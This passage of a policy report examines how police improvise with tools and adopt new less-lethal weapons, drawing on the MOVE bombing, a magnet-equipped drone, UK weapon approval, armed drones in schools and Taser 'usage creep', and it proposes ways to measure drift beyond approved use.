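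Around 4 p.m., city officials met to choose another plan. They considered waiting until morning, but thought that exhausted officers could not secure the area in the dark and that MOVE members might escape through tunnels rumored to run under the neighborhood. They rejected a crane and several kinds of assault as too dangerous. They settled on dropping a satchel of explosives from a helicopter to destroy or dislodge the bunker and open a hole in the roof, and judged the risk of fire negligible. Mayor W. Wilson Goode approved the plan.

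The satchel seems to have missed the bunker, but it started a fire. Sambor then asked the fire commissioner, William Richmond, whether they could let the roof burn to get rid of the bunker and then control the fire. Richmond agreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anger Grows in Aftermath of MOVE Fire*, more than 40 minutes passed before anyone tried to control the fire. It killed eleven people, five of them children, and destroyed 61 houses.

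Goode appointed a commission to investigate. In a draft report quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *MOVE panel scores Philadelphia officials*, the commission called the plan "reckless, ill-conceived, and hastily approved" and Goode "grossly negligent." Its official report (Philadelphia Special Investigation Commission, 1986) found that the bombing, the firing of at least 10,000 rounds and the failure to control the fire were unjustified and excessive force. A grand jury called the city's conduct "an epic of government incompetence" but recommended no criminal charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Hits ‘Incompetence’ in Philadelphia Cult Deaths*. The jury voted 16 to 4 against charges, the Los Angeles Times' *None Indicted in MOVE Bombing but Jury Calls Act ‘Reprehensible’* reports.

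The Third Circuit voted two to one to give the individual officials qualified immunity because they had not violated any clearly established right. A different two-judge majority on the same panel let the constitutional claims against the city continue.

Under a clause like Austin's, Philadelphia officials could have argued that the bomb was a permitted improvisation because they had tried tear gas and had considered and rejected other methods. Their argument would have been weakest on time pressure, since they chose the bomb more than ten hours after the first order to surrender, with the neighbors already gone. Their reasons for not waiting were mostly officer fatigue and darkness, which fresh officers and floodlights might have eased.

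Approval from the mayor himself did not prevent the disaster. The officials needed someone to test their belief that the explosive would not start a fire. They had reason to doubt it, because a few days earlier police had received a letter, signed with the name of MOVE member Ramona Africa, that threatened to burn the house down with the police in it.

Letting the roof burn was a second improvisation, because Goode had approved only the bomb. In a passage quoted by the University of Pennsylvania, the commission condemned Sambor and Richmond for deciding "to use the fire as a tactical weapon." Approval for an improvised use should therefore end as soon as the tool has an effect its users did not plan.

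### The magnet drone in Sacramento County

On June 18, 2026, deputies in Sacramento County, California, surrounded a house while looking for a parolee who had reportedly been seen with a firearm. He did not respond to negotiators. CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff* reports that a drone found him in a corner of the garage, holding a knife, and that deputies thought he was either playing dead or lying in wait. Police1 adds that he was on the floor with his other hand hidden.

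Instead of sending deputies in to disarm a man with a knife, a sheriff's office used a drone. The pilot attached a strong magnet to it, flew it to the man's hand and pulled the knife away. The sheriff's office believes nobody had disarmed a suspect with a drone before. DroneXL (2026) reports that the drone was a $999 model sold to hobbyists.

NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that the man had an altered level of consciousness and had not been setting an ambush. Deputies sent in a robotic dog to clear debris and then a live police dog to seize him. The only reported injury, a minor dog bite for which he was treated, came from a standard police method.

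Any force on the man's hand was very slight. The magnet was also a good choice because a miss would have changed little. The man would still have had the knife and the deputies would still have been outside, whereas the Philadelphia police set a house full of people on fire when they missed the bunker.

The magnet did not make the garage safe, because it could not show what was in the man's hidden hand. Its success with a knife also does not mean it would be safe with a gun. If the man had been holding a pistol with a finger on the trigger, the pull might have fired it.

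### When hours of planning pass for an emergency

The magnet case is a strong argument for letting police improvise. Probably nobody had listed "removing a knife with a magnet" as a use for a hobby drone, and a rule against every unlisted use would have left deputies with more dangerous choices. DLG Learning Center, which trains police in the law, argues that policy should leave officers free to "think outside of the box" because officers have limited training and rarely face such events. Its sample wording is stricter than that argument suggests, since it bars officers from using techniques they have not been trained in and requires those who improvise in a fast-changing situation to explain themselves.

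The argument against the clause is that police can apply it too broadly. In Philadelphia, officials spent the afternoon planning and then acted as if they had no time left. In Los Angeles, officers hit people with flashlights often enough that the chief described the practice as allowed, though the manual had no specific rule on it. Once officers can expect no punishment for improvising, they have less reason to carry the approved tool or ask for a new rule.

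How much checking police must do before improvising should depend on how much time they have. An officer who sees someone about to be stabbed can hit the attacker with whatever is at hand. If nobody is likely to suffer serious harm before a supervisor can answer, the officer should ask. Asking can be quick, as the deputy's radio call in *Scott v. Harris* shows. A stricter rule that allowed improvisation only when there was no time to ask anyone would have forbidden the magnet, because the deputies had time to find one and attach it.

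Supervisors also have to consider the danger of waiting. Police1's *Defusing police use of ‘bomb robots’* quotes the law professor David Jaros, who expects courts to ask "what's the danger in waiting a little longer." It also cites critics who faulted police in Orlando, Florida, for waiting nearly three hours to breach a nightclub during a massacre in June 2016. Officers got several people out in that time, but wounded people can die during a long delay. Supervisors should compare the likely harm from waiting with the likely harm from the new tool, including the harm if it fails. Philadelphia's officials discussed both but badly underestimated the harm from the bomb.

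When there is time to plan, the supervisor should approve a particular use of the tool, with a stated purpose and a point at which officers must stop. The supervisor should also consult someone who understands the main hazard and did not propose the idea. An expert's participation alone is not enough, since Philadelphia's fire commissioner took part in the discussion before the bombing.

A full report makes it harder to disguise a planned use as an emergency. It should record when someone first suggested the tool and when officers used it, because the time between the two shows whether they could have asked for approval. It should also explain why officers did not use an approved tool, as the Los Angeles flashlight rule requires. For a planned use, a supervisor can state the reasons beforehand over a recorded radio channel, so nobody has to reconstruct them later.

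The department then has to decide whether anyone may use the tool this way again. The use will not be new the next time, and other police teams may start carrying magnets after Sacramento County's announcement. If the department adopts the use, it should write down the conditions, for example that the magnet is only for knives until someone has tested it on guns. If it bans the use, it should tell officers what to do instead. The sheriff's office is also subject to AB 481, so the county's supervisors have to approve this use of the drone unless the office's approved policy already covers taking objects from people.

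### A decision procedure

1. **Try what is approved.** If an approved tool, more negotiation or waiting would probably work at an acceptable risk, use that.
2. **Check for a ban.** An improvisation clause does not lift a specific prohibition, such as San Francisco's ban on using robots for deadly force.
3. **Consider the worst likely result.** Include what happens if the tool misses, breaks or starts a fire. If it carries a substantial risk of death or serious injury to anyone, the rules on deadly force apply.
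4. **Apply the time test.** An officer may act alone only if someone is likely to suffer serious harm before a supervisor could answer.
5. **Otherwise, get approval for this use only.** The supervisor checks the main hazard with someone who understands it and sets a stopping point. If the tool has an unplanned effect, officers stop and ask again.
6. **Return to approved tools** as soon as possible, and get medical help for anyone who is hurt.
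7. **Report the whole decision,** including the alternatives, the times and the name of whoever approved it.
8. **Adopt or ban the use by a fixed deadline,** such as 30 days. Until then, nobody may plan to repeat it.

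## Approving a new weapon before anyone uses it

When police want to add a weapon to their regular equipment, there is time for someone independent to test it first. Police in England and Wales need the national government's approval for a new kind of less-lethal weapon, one meant to stop a person with less risk of death than a firearm. An American department can usually buy one and start using it.

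### The British procedure

The current rules are in the College of Policing's *Code of Practice on Armed Policing* (2020). They cover weapons designed for police to use directly on people, for a physical effect, without a substantial risk of death or of serious or permanent injury. They do not cover the batons, irritant sprays and restraints that patrol officers routinely carry. A new weapon goes through these steps:

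1. A police chief assesses the threats the force faces and identifies something that its present equipment cannot do.
2. The police find out whether the weapon needs approval from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. It does if it is a less-lethal weapon that police in England and Wales have never used, if it is a significant change to an approved one, or if it could change "the UK model of policing by consent." The Home Office decides doubtful cases. Below this threshold, the National Police Chiefs' Council may approve the weapon itself.
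3. The Home Office tells the police what evidence to provide. This can include an analysis of the need, a statement of what the weapon must be able to do, and performance trials.
4. The Home Office commissions technical and medical advice from experts who are independent of the manufacturer.
5. The Home Secretary, who heads the ministry, or an official with delegated authority makes the decision. Ethical and social questions count as well as the test results.
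6. Police chiefs may then buy the weapon, but only specially trained officers may use it.

The Home Office can let selected forces deploy a weapon during a trial, so the public may encounter it before the final decision. If officers use it on someone, their chief should consult the independent body that investigates the police.

The medical advice comes from a committee of outside experts called MILLWEC. Under the Home Office's *Framework document* (2025), the committee assesses a specific weapon together with its test results, training, guidance and maintenance. A favorable opinion therefore covers the weapon as trained officers are supposed to use it, and the code warns that the risk is substantially higher when they ignore the guidance. A minister inclined to reject the committee's advice must first offer to discuss it with the chair. But the committee cannot start an inquiry on its own,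 so if police began using an approved weapon in a new way, it could assess the change only if a government department asked it to.

The code is meant to catch such changes. Police must refer every change in a less-lethal weapon to the Home Office, and a significant change in "usage" needs approval just as a technical or physical change does. British police already have Tasers, for example, but mounting one on a drone would change how officers aim it, how far away they stand and whom they can reach, so it would almost certainly need Home Office approval.

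The rules are less clear about a tool that nobody designed as a weapon. A police force that drove a camera robot into a man's legs could argue that the robot falls outside the definition. California's AB 481 handles this case better because it covers unarmed robots and requires new approval for a new purpose.

Police can also ignore the procedure. The government tightened the code after an inquiry found that Greater Manchester Police had been using canisters of CS, a type of tear gas, without the Home Secretary's approval, according to Wired-Gov's *Armed policing code strengthened in response to Grainger Inquiry* (2020). The inquiry was set up to investigate the force's fatal shooting of Anthony Grainger.

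### London's water cannon

Under an earlier version of this procedure, London bought a weapon before it had permission to use it. After riots in several English cities in 2011, the Metropolitan Police identified water cannon as a possible tool against disorder. Police had used them in Northern Ireland but never elsewhere in the United Kingdom. In May 2013, chief constables decided to make a case for them, and in March 2014 they formally asked Home Secretary Theresa May to authorize a German model, the Wasserwerfer 9000, for all of England and Wales. May later gave these dates in a statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2015). In June 2014, while the request was pending, the London mayor's policing office approved the purchase of three used vehicles from the German federal police, which arrived in July.

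The Home Office's *Home Secretary announces water cannon decision* lists the steps that followed: an independent medical review, a review of the police's guidance, training and maintenance documents, and performance trials of the three vehicles. On July 15, 2015, sixteen months after the request, May refused it.

AP's *British government won't let police use water cannons* (2015) reports that May's medical reasons included the risk of concussion and spinal fractures, and the case of a man whom a water cannon had blinded in Germany. May was also "unconvinced" that the 25-year-old machines would work well enough, according to The Independent. Her third reason was public consent, as she thought water cannon could make matters worse in places with a history of unrest or mistrust of the police.

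London's officials disputed the first two reasons. A week later, deputy mayor Stephen Greenhalgh told the London Assembly that engineers had dealt with all 67 faults that the scientific advisers had found, and that he did not know whether May knew this, according to the London Assembly's *Home Secretary wrong on water cannon, says Deputy Mayor* (2015). The BBC's *Police water cannon use rejected by home secretary* reported that the mayor, Boris Johnson, said he could not see the "physiological difference" between people in Northern Ireland and people elsewhere. Police in Belfast had used water cannon that week.

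Johnson had a point about injuries, since a jet of water does the same damage in Belfast as in London, but his argument does not address consent. People in one city may accept a weapon that would turn people in another against the police, and a trial on a test range cannot measure that. Under the 2020 code, a possible effect on policing by consent is now a reason to require national approval.

Published accounts put the total cost at between £322,000 and £329,000 but divide it differently. The BBC gives a purchase price of about £218,000, while City AM's *Boris’s water cannon fetch junk price* gives £85,000 for the vehicles and £240,000 for refitting them. The refit included £32,004 to meet London's emission rules and £970.50 for radios and CD players, according to The Independent's *Boris Johnson’s unusable water cannon sold for scrap*. The city sold all three water cannon unused for £11,025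 in November 2018, a loss of about £311,000. Maintenance and insurance cost £26,000 a year, which would add roughly £110,000 over the four years in storage.

London had reasons to buy early. Johnson said the purchase would save £2.3 million in the long term if May approved the cannon, and the government's scientists needed vehicles to test. But the scientists could perhaps have tested one borrowed vehicle, and London did not need to repaint three before May decided. Early spending can also put pressure on the decision-maker, because a refusal then wastes public money. May refused anyway, which was easier because the money had come from London's budget, not the Home Office's.

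### The federal limit on armed drones

The United States has no similar national procedure for most police weapons. California requires local approval, and some states and cities ban armed drones or robots, but elsewhere a department can often decide alone. Federal aviation law limits armed drones but does not cover robots on the ground. Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many Americans are realizing that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots, which is too sweeping given the state and local bans and the federal limit on drones.

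Section 363 of a 2018 aviation law prohibits flying a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes it. Federal criminal law defines a dangerous weapon as something used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury. A gun clearly qualifies, but a Taser or a canister of pepper gel is harder to classify because it can kill, though it seldom does.

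A bill in Congress would give police a way around the limit. Representatives introduced the first version, the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in May 2025. Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia introduced a nearly identical one, the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on April 15, 2026. The bill would reaffirm the ban on dangerous weapons but have the FAA run a pilot program for police drones with "nonlethal" weapons, including some that may meet the legal definition of a dangerous weapon.

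The bill's definitions determine how much it would allow:

- A nonlethal weapon is one "explicitly designed and primarily employed" to incapacitate people or property at once while minimizing deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. Its effects must be intended to be reversible.
- A nonlethal de-escalation drone is one that law enforcement operates and that carries only nonlethal weapons, though it may also have cameras, strobe lights and devices that make intense sound.
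- An active shooter event is one in which someone is killing or trying to kill people with a firearm or explosive, responding is very dangerous, and the person would remain a threat to life without an immediate use of force.

The last definition is narrow. The Office of Senator Jim Justice says the drones could also help with hostage events, but a hostage-taker who has stopped shooting would probably not qualify under the bill's wording. The definition of a nonlethal weapon is looser because it depends on the designer's intentions. The British definition also refers to design, but it adds that the weapon must not carry a substantial risk of serious injury, and doctors must assess that risk.

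The FAA would have two months to set up the program. It would have to address training, safety and a process for "reviewing and validating" the weapons, but the bill does not require an independent medical assessment. Within three months of the program's end, the agency would report to a House committee, and within another sixty days it would start writing rules for approving police flights. It would have to start this rulemaking even if the drones performed badly, but it could still refuse individual requests.

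As of August 2026, the Senate bill was still in the Commerce Committee, according to Modern Action, a website that helps people write to Congress about bills. Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes one first.

### What manufacturers' promises are worth

Where the law sets few limits, much depends on what companies are willing to sell. In 2022 Axon, which makes the Taser, proposed putting one on a remote-controlled drone to stop school shootings. EFF, one of whose directors sat on Axon's ethics board, says the board had voted firmly against the project. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) reports that Axon halted development after many board members resigned. They had worried that the drones would stun innocent students or that hackers would take them over.

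Axon announced the drone despite the board's vote. The resignations and the public reaction had more effect. But a company that halts a project because of bad publicity can restart it when the publicity fades, and its decision does not bind competitors. Four years later, another company was installing drones in schools for the same purpose.

Skydio, which supplies drones to many American police departments, including New Orleans's, wrote in 2020 that "we will not put weapons on our drones." In a podcast interview on June 15, 2026, chief executive Adam Bry said the company had "gotten some things wrong." 404 Media reported that Skydio's statements had led people to believe it would stop the military from arming its drones, and that Bry now thought customers who risk their lives should decide how to use the drones.

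The interviewer had asked about the military, and Bry did not announce an armed police drone. Skydio's 2020 promise also covered only its own conduct, so a customer who attached a weapon would not have broken it. But EFF takes the interview to mean that Skydio will not restrict what any of its customers do. If so, only the law and a police department's own policy could stop it from arming a Skydio drone, and New Orleans police showed how easily a department can rewrite its policy.

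### Drones against school shooters

In 2026, schools began installing drones designed to use force on people. News reports call the company behind them, based in Austin, Texas, either Mithril Defense or Campus Guardian Angel. Florida is the first state to fund and test such drones inside schools, according to *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* (LaGrone, 2026). The state chose three high schools and budgeted $557,000. The first, Deltona High School, has about 1,700 students and planned to install 39 drones.

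Georgia budgeted $550,000 for five high schools to take part in the program, which runs until June 2027. One of the schools first selected dropped out, and the state replaced it. The others were still deciding whether to take part when WABE last updated *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings*.

A teacher or administrator who sees an attacker presses an alert button. Company pilots in Austin then fly drones through the school, using onboard cameras and maps of the building. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that the crew includes five pilots with a background in drone racing, along with emergency dispatchers and former tactical officers. The drones can distract an attacker with sirens and strobe lights, spray pepper gel, or ram him at up to 60 miles per hour.

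The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds. WABE reports that the drones fly indoors at 30 to 50 miles per hour, so they could cover 660 to 1,100 feet in that time. Flying speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle in a building with 39 drones. The main obstacle may be finding the right person, since several teachers may press their buttons at once while the attacker moves. The drones can break some windows but cannot get through a closed door unless someone opens it.

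The pilots' legal authority to use force is unclear. State legislators approved the money and schools agree to take part, but the news reports do not mention any state rule on when a company pilot may spray or ram someone. A police department's force policy binds its own officers, not a contractor's staff in another state. The Fourth Amendment binds private pilots only if a court finds that they were acting for the government. The involvement of public schools, state money and coordination with police would all support that finding, but government funding alone usually isn't enough.

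The federal rules fit poorly too. The FAA generally doesn't regulate flights inside buildings, so its limit on armed drones may not apply in a school hallway, though it could apply outdoors if a pilot chased someone across the parking lot. The Senate bill would not settle the matter, because it covers drones that law enforcement operates and would let manufacturers fly them only for tests and demonstrations.

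The intended use is also wider than the phrase "active shooter" suggests. Justin Marston, the company's chief executive, said in a story in The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a student pulled a knife. The Senate bill's definition would exclude a knife. Any contract for such drones should state which of these situations it covers.

No one has used the drones in a real shooting. A Police1 article from October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026), describes the 15-second goal and what the Deltona system can do, but gives no results. Florida plans to count violent incidents, measure response times, and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer.

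This evaluation is very unlikely to show whether the drones stop shooters. Blad cites 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in the United States by late May 2026, a rate of about 34 a year. The country has roughly 100,000 public schools. If every school faced the same risk, the eight pilot schools together would average one shooting in several hundred years. At ten times that risk, they would average one every few decades. A year without a shooting would therefore not show that the drones work, and people may tell a survey they feel safer even if they are not.

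Realistic drills could test the drones' most likely failures. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, fears that a pilot would mistake a fleeing student or a police officer for the attacker, especially after a false alarm. A school could stage alarms with actors playing students, officers and attackers, without telling the pilots who is who, and count the mistakes. EFF also warns that an attacker might shoot at a drone and hit people behind it. Demonstrations with stationary mannequins don't test for either danger.

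| Question | London's water cannon | Florida's school drones |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for them? | Police chiefs | State legislators |
| Who tested them? | Government scientists | The company, in simulations and demonstrations |
| Who assessed the injuries they might cause? | Independent medical experts | No independent assessment reported |
| Who decided? | The Home Secretary, who refused | Legislators, who paid, and schools, which agreed |
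| What did officials spend before the evidence was in? | About £325,000 on three vehicles | $557,000, then another $564,000 for a further year |

The United Nations' basic principles on police force, which the British code quotes, favor developing nonlethal weapons and call for evaluating them carefully "to minimise the risk of endangering uninvolved persons," which in a school means nearly everyone. The principles date from 1990 and do not address force by remote control or by autonomous machines. The UN talks on "killer robots" that Guariglia describes in November 2026 were about warfare.

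### Whether distance makes force rarer

Supporters of armed drones expect officers who are out of danger to shoot less often. Senator Justice argues that drones would protect officers "without ever needing to use deadly force." "Ever" is too strong, because a drone can miss and officers may then have to shoot.

Opponents expect officers to use force more often if they can do it from a distance. Guariglia told 404 Media that using force would become "so much less emotionally and physically burdensome" if officers could do it by pressing a button. EFF made a similar argument about Axon's drone in 2022, comparing it to a video game. It added that a person might not hear a drone's commands or might be confused by it. An officer could then mistake confusion for resistance and use force that a conversation would have avoided.

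Neither side cites an experiment or data from actual use, and armed police robots and drones are still too rare to provide much data. Individual cases can support either side. The magnet drone in Sacramento County hurt nobody, while the incident in Dixmont, where a robot delivered an explosive, ended in a shooting.

Both predictions could be true. Suppose a department shoots two people a year and uses no force in most of its other standoffs, because officers wait outside. After it buys armed drones, it might shoot one person a year but spray pepper gel at ten people officers would previously have waited out. Supporters could cite the drop in shootings and opponents the rise in total force.

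A study therefore has to count every use of force, including minor ones, and compare similar incidents in departments with and without the drones. It should also record how long officers waited and whether anyone was in immediate danger. British police already collect some of this data. Since April 2017 they have recorded each use of force, along with the reason, the type of force, any injuries, and the person's age, gender and ethnicity.

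The pilot program in the Senate bill would miss most of this. It would assess how well the drones work against active shooters indoors and how much safer officers are at a distance. Police already have grounds for deadly force in those cases, so almost any other weapon would look like an improvement. If distance makes officers more willing to use force, the increase is more likely to show up in ordinary arrests and standoffs, which the program would not cover.

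## Detecting a tool's drift beyond its approved use

Armed police drones are too new for anyone to know how their use will change over time, but Tasers have a much longer record. A Taser fires two barbed darts on wires and sends a current through them that makes a person's muscles contract. American police adopted it in the 1990s for situations in which they might otherwise have shot someone, but they have since used it on many people they would not have shot. Some of that change is drift, the gradual spread of a tool's use beyond what was authorized, and some of it follows from decisions to authorize more uses. Canada's national police force had trouble telling the two apart because it kept poor records.

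### "Usage creep" in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police

On October 14, 2007, officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) used a Taser on Robert Dziekanski, a man behaving erratically at Vancouver's airport. He lost consciousness within seconds of his arrest and died. The public safety minister asked the Commission for Public Complaints Against the RCMP to examine the force's Taser rules, and three weeks later it published its interim report, *RCMP Use of the Conducted Energy Weapon (CEW)* (2007). The report used the term "usage creep" for two related changes: officers had used Tasers outside the stated purpose, and the RCMP had loosened its rules without properly analyzing the effects.

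The first rule, from December 2001, let officers use a Taser to "subdue individual suspects who resist arrest, are combative or suicidal." They had to consider other methods first and could not use it for crowd control. Over the next six years, the RCMP dropped these conditions, changed "suspects" to "individuals," and required recertification every three years instead of every year. Guidance on when to use a Taser came mostly from the RCMP's general force model, a chart that matches an officer's options to a person's behavior. The chart put the Taser beside pepper spray, as an option against someone who was only "resistant," for example by pulling away.

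Loosening the rules also made drift harder to detect. The commission had faulted officers for using Tasers outside the listed purposes and for not considering other methods. Once the RCMP removed those requirements, reviewers could no longer count such cases as breaches.

The commission traced part of the problem to two principles in the force model: officers should intervene no more than necessary, and they should cause the least harm. Some experts thought a Taser was less likely to injure someone than a wrestling hold. An officer who believed this could conclude that the Taser was the gentler choice even when a hand on the arm would have been enough. Some senior officers who reviewed cases accepted the same reasoning and found nothing wrong with conduct that the head of the RCMP called "totally inappropriate."

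How far Taser use had drifted depends on which original purpose it is compared with. If the Taser was a substitute for a gun, most uses were outside its purpose. The complaints commission analyzed 4,234 usage forms for its final report, also called *RCMP Use of the Conducted Energy Weapon (CEW)* (2008). On 63 percent of the forms, officers answered that the Taser had not avoided lethal force. Only 32 percent of the incidents involved a weapon, counting weapons merely within the person's reach. About 13 percent took place in cell blocks.

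But the RCMP's rule had never limited the Taser to cases where officers might have fired a gun. The 2001 wording allowed officers to shock an unarmed man who fought his arrest. The forms recorded too little about people's behavior to show how many uses broke even that rule. The commission's evidence on this point comes mainly from individual complaints, some of which involved people who were not fighting or actively resisting.

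The commission was most concerned about "push-stun" mode, in which an officer presses the Taser against a person's body. This hurts but usually does not disable the person, so officers use it mainly to make someone obey. In 40 percent of the cases where officers used only this mode, they applied it two or more times.

### What the Canadian totals could not show

The table combines the commission's counts of usage forms with its counts of Tasers in the field. The last column is a simple division.

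| Year | Usage forms | Tasers in the field | Forms per 100 Tasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 84 | 549 | 15 |
| 2003 | 560 | 1,432 | 39 |
| 2004 | 240 | 1,503 | 16 |
| 2005 | 602 | 1,677 | 36 |
| 2006 | 1,124 | 2,206 | 51 |
| 2007 | 1,557 | 2,840 | 55 |

The number of forms rose 2.8-fold from 2003 to 2007. The number of Tasers doubled, which could account for most of the increase, but forms per Taser also rose by about 40 percent. Officers with a Taser may have used it more readily, or they may have become better at filing the form.

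A change in reporting rules probably exaggerated the drop in 2004, when recorded use fell by more than half. In June of that year, the RCMP stopped requiring officers to send every form to headquarters and began requiring only those from certain cases, such as when someone claimed an injury or the officers expected a lawsuit. The full requirement returned in 2005.

Even when the form was mandatory, many officers did not file it. The commission searched the RCMP's database for forms matching 76 public complaints about Taser use and found no form for 52 of them. It also found none for 28 complaints about threats to use a Taser. The overall share of missing forms may have been lower, because complaints are not a random sample. Officers may be less likely to file a form when they have done something wrong, but those cases matter most for detecting drift.

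### What the RCMP changed

The commission's main recommendation was to allow Tasers only against people who were combative or posed a risk of death or grievous bodily harm. The RCMP rejected it and allowed Tasers against "active" resistance. By September 2008, the RCMP (2008) had limited their use to threats to officer or public safety, and it required officers to recertify every year.

In its report covering 2008, the Commission for Public Complaints Against the RCMP (2009) still wanted a "hard floor," a clear statement of when officers must not use a Taser. The RCMP preferred to cover this in training. On May 4, 2010, the RCMP (2010) went further and announced a new policy in response to reviews that included a public inquiry in British Columbia. According to CTV News, officers were to use a Taser only if someone was causing bodily harm or was about to. In *RCMP Taser policy a positive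 development*, the commission expected the clearer threshold to reduce the risk of usage creep.

Recorded use had already fallen by 2008, when officers filed 1,106 forms, compared with 1,557 the year before. In 49 percent of cases they only threatened to use the Taser, up from 28 percent. The number of times they shocked someone therefore fell by about half, from roughly 1,100 to 560. *RCMP Use of the Conducted Energy Weapon*, the commission's report on 2010, records 597 incidents.

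The RCMP's recorded Taser use fell by about 60 percent between 2007 and 2010. Stricter rules and public anger over Dziekanski's death probably both contributed, but the number of officers allowed to carry a Taser may also have fallen by a similar amount. The RCMP had trained 9,132 officers by late 2007, though some of their certificates must have lapsed, and only 2,860 officers were certified in 2010. If the number of certified officers did fall that much, the average certified officer used a Taser about as often in 2010 as in 2007.

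The RCMP also replaced its form in 2010, which made some comparisons with earlier years impossible. The new form asked whether the officer "perceived" a weapon, and the recorded share of incidents with weapons rose sharply. The new form recorded behavior better, however. Officers classed 66 percent of the people involved as assaultive or likely to cause grievous harm or death. The other third is not necessarily drift, because the figures include cases in which officers only drew the Taser, and the new threshold did not apply until May.

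### More Tasers in Chicago

A department can also expand a tool's use openly, by issuing it to more officers. Before March 2010, Chicago police issued Tasers only to sergeants and field training officers. That month the department began issuing about 400 more to patrol officers, aiming to put one in every car. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) used the change to estimate how Tasers affected police use of force overall.

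They couldn't simply compare patrol officers before and after, because crime and other conditions had also changed. They used sergeants, who had Tasers throughout, as a comparison group:

effect = (change among patrol officers) − (change among sergeants)

This comparison works if the two groups' use of force would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Ba and Grogger tested the trends before March 2010 and found no significant difference, except in Taser use. Patrol officers who needed a Taser had called some sergeants to a scene. To exclude these cases, Ba and Grogger compared patrol officers with sergeants who had acted without patrol officers.

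In the first two and a half years, Taser use rose sharply and replaced only a little other force. Total use-of-force incidents rose by just over 10 percent, or 0.277 per 100 officers per month, which would be about 28 more incidents a month for 10,000 patrol officers. The evidence for this increase is moderate, since the result was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Washington's state patrol recorded a larger rise, from 269 incidents in the year before it adopted Tasers to 469 in the year after, but that comparison had no control group.

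In late 2012 Chicago bought a new Taser model and retrained its officers, with more coverage of medical risks and legal liability. Taser use then fell but stayed at about twice its pre-2010 level. Officers also used Tasers more often in place of other kinds of force, both milder and more severe. Chicago Policy Review's *The Mixed Effects of Tasers in Civilian-Police Encounters* takes this as a sign that Tasers may reduce total force when officers are properly trained. That is plausible, but sergeants and patrol officers retrained at the same time, so the study has no comparison group for the training's effect.

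Many departments buy Tasers to reduce police shootings. Ba and Grogger found no evidence of this reduction in Chicago and reached the same conclusion in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). Fewer officers were injured, but the number of injured civilians did not change. The data cover only 733 firearm incidents in eleven years, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The data also omit juveniles and injury severity, and officers did not have to report much of the mildest force.

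None of this was necessarily drift in the strict sense, because Chicago's policy let officers use Tasers on people who actively resisted, and the additional uses may all have met that condition. A department that checked only for breaches could have found none while its officers used more force than before, so it also has to check whether the tool produces the benefit that justified buying it.

### Britain's wider issue of Tasers

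British police widened Taser use in stages. In a 2003 trial, they could use Tasers only against armed suspects. After assessing the trial and consulting others, they extended use to people who posed a serious risk of violence, armed or not. By 2008, forces were testing Tasers with officers who did not carry firearms. The Canadian commission cited this as an example of how to widen a rule, because the evidence came before the change.

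Recorded Taser use still doubled between the years ending March 2018 and March 2021, from about 17,000 to 34,500, according to the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025). The Home Office attributes this to more trained officers, more Tasers and better recording. Use has been steady since, with 33,421 reports in the year ending March 2025. Officers discharged the Taser in 8 percent of the reports that specified how they used it. In the rest, they drew it, aimed it or otherwise used it as a warning. Comparable figures don't go back to 2003 because the Home Office changed its recording method in April 2017.

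Whether the British figures show drift depends on which rule is applied. In the latest year, officers listed possession of a weapon as a factor in 65 percent of reports on less-lethal weapons, nearly all of which were Tasers. Up to a third of these uses would have been unauthorized under the 2003 trial's rule, but they may all be legitimate under the later rule, which can allow use on an unarmed person. The 65 percent figure is also imprecise, because officers choose which factors to list and a listed weapon might have been in a pocket.

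In *Use of Force by the Police in Northern Ireland* (2026), the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) reported 22,827 uses of force in the year to March 2026, up 20 percent, while Taser use fell. A reviewer would need both the total and the Taser figure to notice the increase and rule out the Taser as its source.

### How to measure drift

If officers use a tool N times in a year and a share s of those uses is within the approved purpose, the number outside it is

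outside uses = N × (1 − s).

Suppose a department approves a robot for searching buildings that may contain an armed person. In the first year, officers deploy it 100 times, and 80 percent of the deployments fit that purpose. Three years later, they deploy it 400 times, and 50 percent of the deployments fit.

| | First year | Fourth year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deployments | 100 | 400 | 4 times |
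| Within the approved purpose | 80 | 200 | 2.5 times |
| Outside it | 20 | 200 | 10 times |

The count of uses alone would show that officers use the robot more, but not that outside uses grew much faster than approved ones and now make up half the total. The approved share alone can also mislead, because even if it had stayed at 80 percent, outside uses would have risen from 20 to 80. They actually rose to 200. Of the 180 additional outside uses, 60 therefore come from using the robot more and 120 from the fall in the approved share. The department might deal with the first group by limiting how many robots it buys, but it has to deal with the second by changing what officers do with them.

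The department also needs to know how many robots it owned and what share of deployments it recorded each year. Suppose recorded deployments rose from 100 in the first year to 400 in the fourth. If the department owned 10 robots in the first year and 40 in the fourth, each robot went out as often as before, on average. If it recorded only half of its deployments in the first year but all of them in the fourth, the real number only doubled, from 200 to 400.

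Someone other than the officer should decide whether a use fits the purpose, because an officer can describe almost anyone as resistant. On the forms for 2008, Canadian officers reported that a Taser had avoided lethal force in 54 percent of cases, but the commission found that many of their own written accounts did not support the claim. Reviewers can read a random sample instead of every report. If they read 100 of the 400 and found that half were outside the purpose, the true share would very probably be between 41 and 59 percent, clearly above 20 percent.

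To do these calculations, a department needs:

- **The approved purpose, with dates.** It should keep the original wording after a revision and measure against both.
- **Every use,** including threats and displays. Otherwise a shift from shocking people to warning them would look like a fall in use.
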